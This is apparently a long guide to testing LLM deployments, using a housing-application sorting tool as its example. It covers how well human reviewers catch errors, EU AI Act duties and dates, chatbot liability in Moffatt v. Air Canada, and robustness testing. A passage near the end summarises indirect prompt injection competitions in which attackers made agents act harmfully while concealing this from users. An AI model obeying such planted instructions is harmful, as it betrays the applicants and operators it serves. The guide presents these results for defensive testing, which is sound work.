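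In a year the LLM sorts 10,000 applications and gets 400 wrong. At a catch rate of 35 per cent, human review catches 140 of these errors and misses about 260, with an interval of roughly 210 to 300 missed. At three minutes a case, the review takes 500 hours, or about three and a half hours for each error caught.

That assumes reviewers never spoil a correct mark. In general,

errors after review = *N* × [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*]

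where *N* is the number of cases, *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of errors that reviewers correct, and *f* is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. If *f* is just 2 per cent, reviewers add 192 errors to the 260 they missed. The office ends up with 452 wrong marks, having started with 400. It breaks even when *f* is about 1.5 per cent.

The office might still keep the review if the two kinds of error differ enough in severity. Moving a family out of a car six weeks sooner is worth many wasted ten-minute checks. The office should therefore count severe errors separately, but a set of 60 planted errors may include too few severe ones for a precise estimate. If ten are severe and reviewers catch three, the confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 11 to 60 per cent.

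The office should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, based on how many remaining errors it could defend. If it could defend 40 wrong marks a year, reviewers have to catch 90 per cent of the 400. The office can be reasonably sure that they do if the whole confidence interval is above 90 per cent, which requires them to catch at least 59 of the 60 planted errors.

Organizations need drills to test how quickly they can stop a system. Someone triggers a fault in a test copy without warning, preferably at an awkward hour, and times how long the system takes to halt. In a hypothetical case where an agent sends 20 letters a minute and takes 45 minutes to halt, a real fault would leave the office with 900 letters to retract.

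### When there aren't enough people

Reviewers' time often limits oversight before their skill does. Hindi (2025), writing for the University of Michigan, reports Green's point that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. If the housing office has 200 hours rather than 500 to review its 10,000 applications, each gets 72 seconds. The planted-error test should then also allow 72 seconds per application, because a test with more time would not show how well reviewers catch errors in practice.

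Rudolf Rojas, who runs IT programmes and leads on security at the US Agriculture Department, called a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026. He wants AI agents to do the work and then report back. But Will reports that Rojas would let them run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and a minimal role. The agency would also need a good risk management framework, an analysis of its networks, and a "demilitarized zone", which is a buffer between its internal systems and the internet. It would have to monitor the networks and tools continuously on zero-trust principles, meaning that no user or program gets access merely because it is already inside.

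Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued at the same event for keeping humans in the loop. Phogat compared using AI to handing a gun to a child, in that whoever hands it over remains responsible for the consequences.

Rojas's conditions make sense for computer security, where the main worry is that an agent will damage or leak something it can reach. They would not help a farmer whose loan application an LLM had misread, because the agent would have stayed within its permissions and the network would look normal. Using these conditions for decisions about people also requires a way to detect wrong decisions.

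### When to stop counting on the reviewer

A deployer should drop the claim that people oversee the system effectively if any of these is true:

- the system acts faster than anyone can respond, and nobody can undo what it does;
- reviewers can't see anything that would reveal the error, however long they look;
- the catch rate is still below the pass mark after the deployer has changed the staffing, training or screen layout and tested again;
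- reviewers add as much harm as they remove.

The office then has to rely on other safeguards, and each needs its own test. A fixed rule could send every application that mentions a newborn baby or sleeping in a car to a caseworker, whatever mark the LLM gave it. A delay before a decision takes effect leaves time to reverse it. The office could also replace the hurried review of every application with a careful review of a random sample. Reading 500 applications for 20 minutes each takes about 167 hours, a third of the original time. This would correct only about 20 of the 400 errors, but it would give the office a far better estimate of how often the tool is wrong, and for whom. If these safeguards don't reduce the remaining errors to a number the office could defend, it shouldn't use the system to sort applications.

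Once Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act apply to a high-risk use, the office will have to keep competent overseers in place even if its own tests show that they catch only a third of the errors. It can still decline to count them as protection when it decides whether to deploy. It should also give the caseworkers the test result in writing, so that a manager can't later blame one of them for missing an error that the office expected most of its staff to miss.

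## Testing legal compliance

Legal compliance means that a particular use follows all the laws that apply to it, so no provider can sell a "compliant model". The same LLM might summarise parking complaints in Lyon, screen nursing applicants for a hospital in Munich and advise tenants in Vancouver. The parking summaries raise few legal questions beyond privacy. The hospital must comply with employment and discrimination law and, from December 2027, with the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The tenancy service probably falls outside that Act, but its operator may be giving legal advice without a licence.

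The Act puts some duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, but meeting those duties does not show that a hospital may use the company's model to screen nurses.

### From a list of laws to a file of evidence

The housing office can base the test on its description of the use. It lists the laws that apply, assigns each duty to the provider or to itself, gathers evidence that the duty is being met, and records what is unsettled. The table assumes that the office is in the EU and also runs a chatbot that answers applicants' questions.

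| Area of law | A question to settle | Who mainly answers for it | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | May the office put applicants' health and family details into this system? | The office | An impact assessment; a trace of where one real file goes |
| Discrimination | Does the tool wrongly mark some groups as routine more often? | The office | Error rates by group |
| Professional licensing | Does the chatbot give advice that only a lawyer may give? | The office | A lawyer's reading of 100 conversations |
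| Consumer and product liability | Who pays when a wrong answer or a faulty update causes a loss? | Both | The contract, insurance and incident records |
| Sector rules | Does housing law require an official to decide, or to give reasons by a deadline? | The office | Past decisions checked against the statute |
| AI law | Is the use prohibited, high-risk or neither? | Both | A written classification; the provider's documents |

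Assigning the duties is harder than it looks in the third column, because a deployer can become a provider. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* covers this shift and the provider's own duties under the AI Act. Suppose the office buys a general writing assistant and instructs it to sort housing applications. The company that sold the assistant never intended it for a high-risk use, so the office may take on the provider's duties, which are much heavier than a deployer's. A contract can require the seller to hand over documents or pay compensation, but it can't remove the office's legal duties.

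Evidence of legal compliance must concern the specific use of the model, and outsiders must be able to follow it. Since the 2026 amendments, a body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, can obtain AI Act documentation through the regulator that supervises AI systems. That regulator can request the documents from the deployer, according to the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

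For the last step, the office needs a third entry, "unsettled", besides "met" and "not met". An unsettled entry should give the legal question, a named lawyer's opinion, what the office will do if that opinion proves wrong, and a date to review the question. Without this option, a project team under pressure will be tempted to enter every doubtful duty as met. The system passes if no current duty is "not met" and the office could accept the fallback for each unsettled one.

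### Who answers for a chatbot's promise

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot answered that travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after flying, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page that ruled out reductions after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within a week of the first booking, but didn't get the refund.

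In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a misleading answer from the airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found all five elements proven and ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

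Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but didn't explain why customers should check one part of its site against another. Finally, it relied on contract terms but never produced them.

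The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been an LLM, but the reasoning applies either way. If anything, an LLM makes the problem bigger, because it can word a wrong promise differently for every customer, and nobody at the company will have read any of those versions.

As Business Law Today concedes, this decision came from a tribunal, not a court. It concerned a small sum, one Canadian province and a commercial relationship. Countries will differ on whether a public housing office owes an applicant the same duty, and that question belongs among the unsettled entries. Rivers also did not have to decide whether a prominent warning that the chatbot makes mistakes would have made Moffatt's reliance unreasonable. A deployer would be unwise to count on such a warning, because it is hard to defend a service that invites people to ask about their rights and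 then tells them not to believe the answers.

The office can test for this kind of liability cheaply. It writes 150 questions (an illustrative number) whose answers are in its published rules, concentrating on deadlines, exceptions and money. It asks the chatbot each question in several wordings, and a housing officer compares the answers with the rules. Before launch, the office has to fix any contradiction that could make an applicant lose money or a place in the queue. It repeats the test whenever the rules or the chatbot change.

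An office that deploys a chatbot also needs a procedure for errors that testing misses. In February 2023, three months after Moffatt's booking, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund. The office should correct the answer, compensate the person who complained, and search its logs for others who received the same promise.

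### Risk classes and duties in the AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, divides AI systems into four levels of risk.

The top tier consists of nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and recognising emotions in workplaces and schools. A call centre that uses AI to judge from employees' voices whether they are cheerful could be breaking the law, even if the judgments are accurate. The ninth prohibition, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

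High-risk systems are legal but subject to many conditions. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, education, and access to essential services such as credit and public benefits. The housing office's use of its sorting tool is probably listed there. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, as in robot-assisted surgery. The 2026 amendments narrowed this second category by excluding components that only assist users, improve efficiency or add convenience.

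Limited-risk systems are the next tier down and mainly have to meet the transparency duties of Article 50. The Act requires very little of all other systems.

A listed use can fall outside the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must document its assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. Providers therefore have much the same incentive as the US agencies that relabelled their systems. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes draft European Commission guidelines that clarify the thresholds and the role of human oversight in classification.

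The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, control the quality of its data, document it and run a quality management system. It must also build in logs, instructions, human oversight and robustness, which Articles 12 to 15 cover. For the deployer, the text of Article 26 that the European Commission publishes adds several duties to those on oversight, notice and logs:

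- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities;
- tell employees and their representatives before using the system at work;
- if it is a public authority, register its use, and refuse any system that is missing from the EU database.

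When data protection law requires an impact assessment, the deployer must use the provider's instructions to carry it out. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights.

The duty to follow the instructions is probably the easiest of these duties for deployers to breach by accident. If the instructions describe a tool for summarising applications but caseworkers use it to rank them, the office is in breach even if the rankings are excellent.

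### The new dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties a few days before most of them were due to apply on 2 August 2026.

Sources give different dates for the Regulation's adoption because the process had several steps. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved the text on 29 June. The two institutions signed the Regulation on 8 July, the date in its official title. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

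| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions; a duty to develop staff's understanding of AI, which the 2026 Regulation softened |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest of the Act, including the transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; marking of synthetic text, images, audio and video by generative systems that were on sale before August |
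| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the products covered by Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The last row matters to the housing office. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's rules on high-risk systems don't apply to a system that was already on the market or in use when the duties began, unless its design changes significantly. Even so, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the office starts using its sorting tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, it could run the tool for more than two and a half years before having to meet the high-risk duties.

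For a private buyer, the exemption has no end date. It depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale, so a recruitment firm could buy a CV sorter in 2029 and have none of the high-risk duties because another firm bought the same product in 2027.

It is unclear how this will work for LLM systems, whose providers replace the underlying model every few months. A new model could easily alter which families the tool marks as urgent, and a regulator might well call that a significant change in design. Until someone with authority settles the question, the office should assume that a new model ends the exemption.

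### One published standard

A law that demands "appropriate" accuracy or oversight does not tell engineers how much is enough, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the Commission requests these standards, and the European standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write them. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence otherwise.

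By October 2026 the AI Act had one such standard, EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. It gained its legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission published a reference to it in the Official Journal.

EN 18286 changes rather little for a deployer, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) declares that the standard "changes everything". It supports Article 17, which concerns how a provider organises its work, including who is responsible, how it controls changes and what it documents. A provider could follow the standard faithfully and still sell a tool that sorts housing applications badly. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to come.

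Even a full set of standards may not include the pass/fail thresholds that deployers want. Galisai (2026) argues that AI is unusually hard to standardise because its behaviour is partly random, depends on data and changes over a system's life, and because methods for evaluating it are immature. Galisai recommends general standards that set out the process and the kinds of evidence, with separate profiles that set the thresholds for each sector. Under this plan, a housing office would not have thresholds to test against until someone wrote the housing profile.

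It also matters who writes the standards. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open. An office that will later rely on the standards for a presumption of conformity has an interest in knowing who argued for which clause in them.

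In the meantime a deployer can work from the following:

- the text of the Act. The law firm behind Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks every change in colour, which helps because many older guides still give the old dates;
- the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, with a note that the final version may differ;
- draft standards, such as the German institute's framework with its clauses on oversight, as checklists without legal force;
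- a contract that obliges the provider to supply now what the Act will require from December 2027;
- the provider's evidence of conformity with EN 18286, if it has any, as information about the provider.

The amended Act calls for Commission guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements. By 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply, the Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale, with a voluntary template.

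### Measuring compliance automatically

Lawyers are expensive and an LLM can produce thousands of answers a day, so researchers have tried to automate compliance checks. An early attempt was COMPL-AI, a set of benchmarks that ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released in 2024. Its developers translated the AI Act's broad principles into technical requirements, matched these to existing tests and scored 12 LLMs. They found weaknesses, particularly in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. Those models are long out of date, and the suite has since changed, so a score is hard to interpret without its version number. A more basic limitation is that the suite scores models rather than the ways people use them.

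Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, moves the measurement to the system in use. Dussert criticises the "compliance fiction" that a system which passed an audit at launch remains compliant afterwards, although users soon ask things that nobody anticipated. The proposed software, GOVLLM, has a panel of LLM judges score each answer as people use the system. Each judge gives the answer a score between 0 and 1 on criteria such as transparency and data protection, and the overall score is

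S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each s is the score on one criterion, each w is that criterion's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Every criterion also has its own minimum. A model that falls below any minimum receives no more work, however high its overall score. When the judges disagree strongly, the design calls for a person to decide.

Dussert tested four small judge models on 49 annotated question-and-answer pairs, and their agreement with the annotations ranged from 51.5 to 69.1 per cent. The judges answered yes-or-no checklists, so if both answers were about equally common, the worst judge did little better than random guessing. Changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Dussert has not yet tested whether disagreement between judges indicates legal uncertainty.

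When breaches are rare, as they usually are, a judge with roughly this accuracy flags far more lawful answers than unlawful ones. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 answers break a rule (an invented rate), and that a judge is right 69 per cent of the time about lawful and unlawful answers alike. It would flag 138 of the 200 breaches, along with 3,038 lawful answers. Staff would have to read about 23 flagged answers to find each breach, and would still miss 62 breaches.

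The judges were tiny models running on a laptop, and the leading models would probably do much better. But using those models normally means sending applicants' conversations to an outside company. Data protection law allows this if the office can show that it meets certain conditions, so Dussert goes too far in treating local checking as a general legal requirement for this reason.

Compliance is harder to test when the rules call for judgment. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, requires promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading", and its Consumer Duty requires firms to "deliver good outcomes for retail customers". A promotion can contain every required disclaimer and still mislead. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tests whether an LLM can apply such principles, using 168 invented cryptoasset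 promotions.

On ordinary examples, a judge model with 120 billion parameters was right 96 per cent of the time about whether promotions were "fair, clear and not misleading" and 74 per cent of the time about good outcomes. Sarkar then added reassuring phrases, such as a statement that the client can absorb a total loss, to promotions that broke the rules. Accuracy on the first principle was still 92 per cent, but on good outcomes it fell to 27 per cent because the judge passed bad promotions that contained these phrases.

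Each of these last two figures is based on only about 14 promotions. Sarkar alone labelled the examples, which came from the same model that acted as judge. On the doctored promotions about good outcomes, a second judge from another model family agreed with the first barely more often than expected by chance. Sarkar concludes that the model is at fault, but disagreement alone doesn't show which judge was right.

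No judge, however good its model, can establish from the doctored promotions whether the client can absorb a total loss, because that is a fact about the client. A human compliance officer would ask for the client's file. Similarly, if caseworkers have typed "reviewed application in full" 400 times in a log, an automated judge can't establish from the log whether they did so. Deployers can use these judges to choose which cases a person reads first. Before doing so, they should insert false reassurances into known bad cases and count how many the judge passes.

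### Lawful and untrustworthy, useful and unlawful

A system can meet every legal duty and still be unfit for use. The recruitment firm that buys its CV sorter in 2029 has no high-risk duties, while a firm that buys a near-identical product that first went on sale in January 2028 has all of them, even though applicants face the same risk at both firms.

The reasons the Regulation gives for postponing the duties are that standards, guidance and national authorities were late and that compliance would cost too much without them. These reasons give the housing office no ground for confidence in its sorting tool. If the EU had postponed the duties because it found the risks smaller than expected, one could object with some force that legislators have already weighed the risks and costs, and that a deployer that demands more is replacing the law with its own opinions. Testing more than the law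 requires also imposes nothing on anyone else, because the office is only deciding what it is willing to use on people who can't choose another housing office.

Conversely, a useful system can break a rule written for other circumstances. Many places allow only lawyers to give individual legal advice, partly to protect clients from incompetent advisers. A chatbot that reliably told tenants whether their rent increase was valid could break such a rule, even if its users would otherwise have had no advice.

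To find out whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, the housing office needs to know which applicants belong to that minority, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. The AI Act originally gave providers of high-risk systems, but not deployers, a legal basis for using it to detect and correct bias, even though a deployer's own choices can cause the bias. An office that ran this check without some other legal basis would have broken data protection law while trying to comply with discrimination law. The 2026 Regulation extended the permission to deployers in exceptional cases where the data is strictly necessary and strict safeguards are in place.

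A deployer should still refuse a use that is clearly unlawful, however beneficial it seems. Nearly everyone launching a product believes that it does good and that the rule blocking it is outdated, and the people the rule protects have no say in that decision. Instead, the chatbot could explain the general rules on rent increases and pass individual cases to a lawyer. The office could also ask the regulator for an opinion, or apply to a regulatory sandbox, in which authorities supervise the trial of a new system. The 2026 Regulation lets the EU's AI Office run one for some systems, though a sandbox for AI law won't necessarily suspend a rule about who may practise as a lawyer.

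The office should also record why it refused a system. For example, it could write "Failed: licensing law; correct in 194 of 200 test cases" (invented figures). Legislators could then see what tenants may be losing because of the rule, and the office would know which systems to reconsider if the rule changes.

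## Testing technical robustness

The housing office's tool might sort last year's applications well and still do badly when someone uploads a blurred scan or the benefits database goes down. Technical robustness is how well a system's performance holds up when conditions change. To test it, the office measures the tool on ordinary cases, makes one kind of change, and measures again. It needs to try four kinds:

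- the same case, repeated or reworded;
- cases unlike those in the test set;
- faults in the tools and data that the system depends on;
- deliberate attack.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn the comparison into a ratio,

R = accuracy after the change ÷ accuracy before it

and count anything above 1 as 1. If the tool is right about 95 per cent of ordinary applications and 76 per cent of reworded ones (invented figures), R is 0.8.

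The office shouldn't look at R alone, because a system that guesses at random also scores about 1. When Sarkar tested ways of judging cryptoasset promotions, three simple text-comparison models did no better than chance at recognising good outcomes. Yet they were less affected by the doctored promotions than the LLM was, because they couldn't process the reassuring phrases as evidence.

The first measurement can also be wrong. One of Rabanser and colleagues' benchmarks had 50 airline customer-service tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, so the team used only the remaining 26. An office that tests a model on its own past decisions should have a second caseworker check those decisions first, since some were probably wrong.

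### What Article 15 requires

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act (European Commission, official text) requires providers to design high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle.

The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must limit the risk that the system's biased output becomes its future input. For example, a sorting tool that learned from the marks caseworkers had accepted could gradually reinforce its own mistakes.

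The system must also resist outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against tampering with training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

Article 15 sets no thresholds and leaves the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions. So even after the article starts to apply to uses like the housing office's in December 2027, the office will probably have to decide for itself how large a drop in performance it can accept.

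### Repeating and rewording the same case

An LLM's answers vary partly because it normally generates text with some randomness. Developers can often set that randomness to zero, but this doesn't make the system fully consistent. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever the model allowed and ran each task five times, but agents still often failed at tasks they had completed on another run. Possible causes include tiny rounding differences that depend on how busy the provider's servers are.

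For its own test, the office could run 200 old applications unchanged, five times each. It would then write three new versions of each, altering only things that shouldn't affect the mark, such as the order of the paragraphs, and run each version five times too. An LLM can draft the new versions, but a caseworker should check that the meaning hasn't changed. An application passes the test only if all 20 marks are right.

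This standard is demanding because small error rates compound. A tool that is right 97 per cent of the time will get ten independent cases all right only about 74 per cent of the time (0.97 to the tenth power). An AI agent that has to complete ten steps in a row could therefore fail at about a quarter of its tasks.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably current models answer simple questions. The researchers wrote 136 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three close variants of each. They asked each of 18 models all 544 questions six times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8 per cent on a stricter score, the chance of answering all four versions of a question correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in total.

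Models that scored similarly on single tries could differ widely when they had to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter score.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 per cent of single tries. It got all four tries at a question right 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 91 per cent expected if the tries had been independent. When it failed a question, it usually failed every time. Failures across the four wordings of a question were much closer to independent, so a model that got one wording wrong often got the other three right. An office that only repeats its test cases will therefore miss many failures that rewording would expose.

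Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter score came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes. Running the tool three times and taking the majority mark can help with the occasional errors but not the consistent ones. To deal with consistent errors, the office has to find out which applications cause them and send those to a caseworker. It could start with applications that include scanned documents or photographs, since about 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

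These failure rates are probably higher than an office would see on equally simple everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Individual volunteers got only 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, and nobody tested whether they would answer the variants consistently. The housing office should also give some of its reworded applications to caseworkers, or it may reject a tool for failing a standard of consistency that its own staff don't meet.

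Three runs per test case is a reasonable minimum, and a high-stakes use justifies more. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports tests of whether a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused harmful requests. A single run gave the same result as the majority of 20 runs for 92.5 per cent of the requests, and three runs raised this to 95 per cent.

### Cases unlike the test set

Next year's applications will differ from last year's. The council may change its priority rules, a flood may bring in homeowners who have never applied before, or a charity may start submitting 40-page files for its clients. The office can list such changes, collect or write, say, 50 cases of each kind, and keep them away from whoever adjusts the tool. It then compares the tool's accuracy on each kind with that on ordinary cases, and counts how often the tool passes an unfamiliar case to a person.

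Small changes to medical exam questions have sharply lowered models' scores. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice for 68 questions. All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93 to 84 per cent, and Llama 3.3 70B from 81 to 43 per cent.

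Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models rely on familiar patterns rather than reasoning. That may be partly right, but the new questions are also harder because they require ruling out every other option, not just picking the one that looks best. No doctors took the changed test for comparison. The models are also old, and the two that reasoned at length before answering had the smallest drops. It is safer to conclude that an exam score depends partly on the exam's format, so a hospital can't assume that the score will carry over to its own notes.

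A newer study found a smaller effect from a single change but a large one from repeated changes. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, told 16 models that more than one option could be correct, instead of the usual instruction that only one is. The median score fell from 86 to 80 per cent. They then had an automated attacker alter questions that each model had answered correctly, for up to five rounds, and about 94 per cent of the correct answers became wrong. The attacker could see each reply and choose its next change accordingly, so this figure reflects a deliberate search for failures, and ordinary patients in a clinic should cause far fewer.

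### Faults in connected tools and data

The office tests for faults by copying the system and breaking one connection at a time in the copy. The benefits database might time out, return an error, send back an empty record or rename a field. For every case, the tester records whether the tool still reached the right mark, stopped and handed the case to a person, or continued and got it wrong.

Only the last of these should count as a failure. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) likewise count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and refers the case to a person. But the office needs a limit on handovers, because a tool that hands over every case whenever the database is slow doesn't save anyone time.

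Current models seem to handle obvious faults fairly well. Rabanser and colleagues made connected tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, and separately changed the names and formats those tools used. Most of the 15 models did nearly as well as before, but rewording the instructions reduced many models' accuracy more. The team cautions that it tested only some of the changes agents encounter in practice.

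Faults that produce no error message are more worrying. Pan, Hong and Xie describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The LLM presents it as current, a technician follows it, and the repair is wrong, although no single part of the system seems to have failed. The housing office can test for this by putting last year's priority rules in the folder that the tool reads and seeing whether any person or automated check detects them.

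Article 15 suggests redundancy as a protection, and it works best when the backup fails for different reasons from the main system. If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors independently, both miss the same error only 1 per cent of the time (invented figures). Pan, Hong and Xie warn against multiplying rates without evidence of independence, because agents that use the same model tend to fail together. If the second checker is another copy of the same LLM, the share that both miss could be close to 10 per cent. The office can find out by counting the errors that both checkers miss.

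### Deliberate attack

An LLM that reads documents from strangers may treat text inside them as instructions. An applicant, or someone who has tampered with an applicant's letter, could add text meant for the sorting tool rather than the caseworker. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the model do something harmful without revealing it in the final reply to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and no model resisted every attack. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*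 (2025), participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times.

An attacker can try repeatedly, so even a success rate of 0.5 per cent matters. If each attempt were independent, 200 attempts would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. In the competition, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the attackers didn't seem to be running out of ideas.

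The conditions also made attacks easier than they usually are. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger, while a real attacker would often have to guess. The models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better, but a deployer shouldn't assume so, because the more capable models in the competition were only slightly more resistant.

A useful attack test needs skilled people, or software, that can change tactics after each attempt. A fixed list of known attacks goes out of date quickly, and Dziemian and colleagues cite defences with no reported successful attacks until attackers adapted to them. The office should authorise the testers in writing, give them a copy of the system with invented applicants, and agree beforehand on a list of harmful outcomes and the number of hours for testing. After the office fixes the problems they find, a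 different team should test the system again.

A system should not pass merely because no attack succeeded, since the testers may have been unskilled or short of time. It is safer to assume that some attack will eventually work and to test how much harm it could do. The office could tolerate a hidden instruction that gets one application wrongly marked urgent, but it should refuse a system in which the same instruction could change how other families' applications are marked or send their files to a stranger. The surest way to prevent that is to give the tool no permission to do either.

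### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the office runs 300 applications through the tool and finds no serious failure. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

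The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) traces the result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI safety tests.

| To show a failure rate below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

A run of 300 trials without a serious failure shows only that the rate of such failures is probably below 1 per cent. An office that handles 10,000 applications a year could still have almost 100 serious failures in that time.

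If one trial fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the office would have needed roughly 470 trials to show a failure rate below 1 per cent. It should set the number of trials in advance, because adding more until the result looks good makes the bound misleadingly low. If it repairs the fault instead, it has a new system and must start counting again.

Clean results are also less informative when failures are rare. Kaur compares a given failure rate with a rate half as high. A clean result in 520 trials is about 14 times as likely at a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent as at 1 per cent, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. The same result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05 per cent as at 0.1 per cent, so the office learns almost nothing about which of those rates is true.

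The rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running 30 applications ten times each is much closer to 30 trials than to 300, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The bound will also be too low if the test contains only tidy, typed applications, or if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The rule does not cover attackers, because they choose the cases most likely to fail rather than random ones.

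Most offices cannot run 30,000 trials and check every answer, but they can concentrate on the cases where a failure would do the most harm. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of applications mention a newborn. If the tool handles 300 of these without a failure, its failure rate on them is probably below 1 per cent. Failures of this kind would then affect fewer than 1 in 5,000 of all applications. To show the same thing with randomly chosen applications, the office would need about 15,000 trials without a failure.

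For failures so rare that even this doesn't work, the office needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model, such as the fixed rule that sends these applications to a caseworker.

### When a pass expires

Pan, Hong and Xie argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. They also argue that the evidence is no longer valid when the model, its tools or the documents it draws on change.

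Many models let the deployer choose how much they reason before answering. Less reasoning is usually cheaper, but it can greatly reduce performance. When Kelly and colleagues lowered this setting from high to low on Gemini 4 Carbon, its strict score fell from 80.5 to 63.1 per cent. On mathematical and rule-following questions it fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent, while on images it hardly changed. An office that lowered the setting to save money and then checked only a few scanned letters could easily miss this drop.

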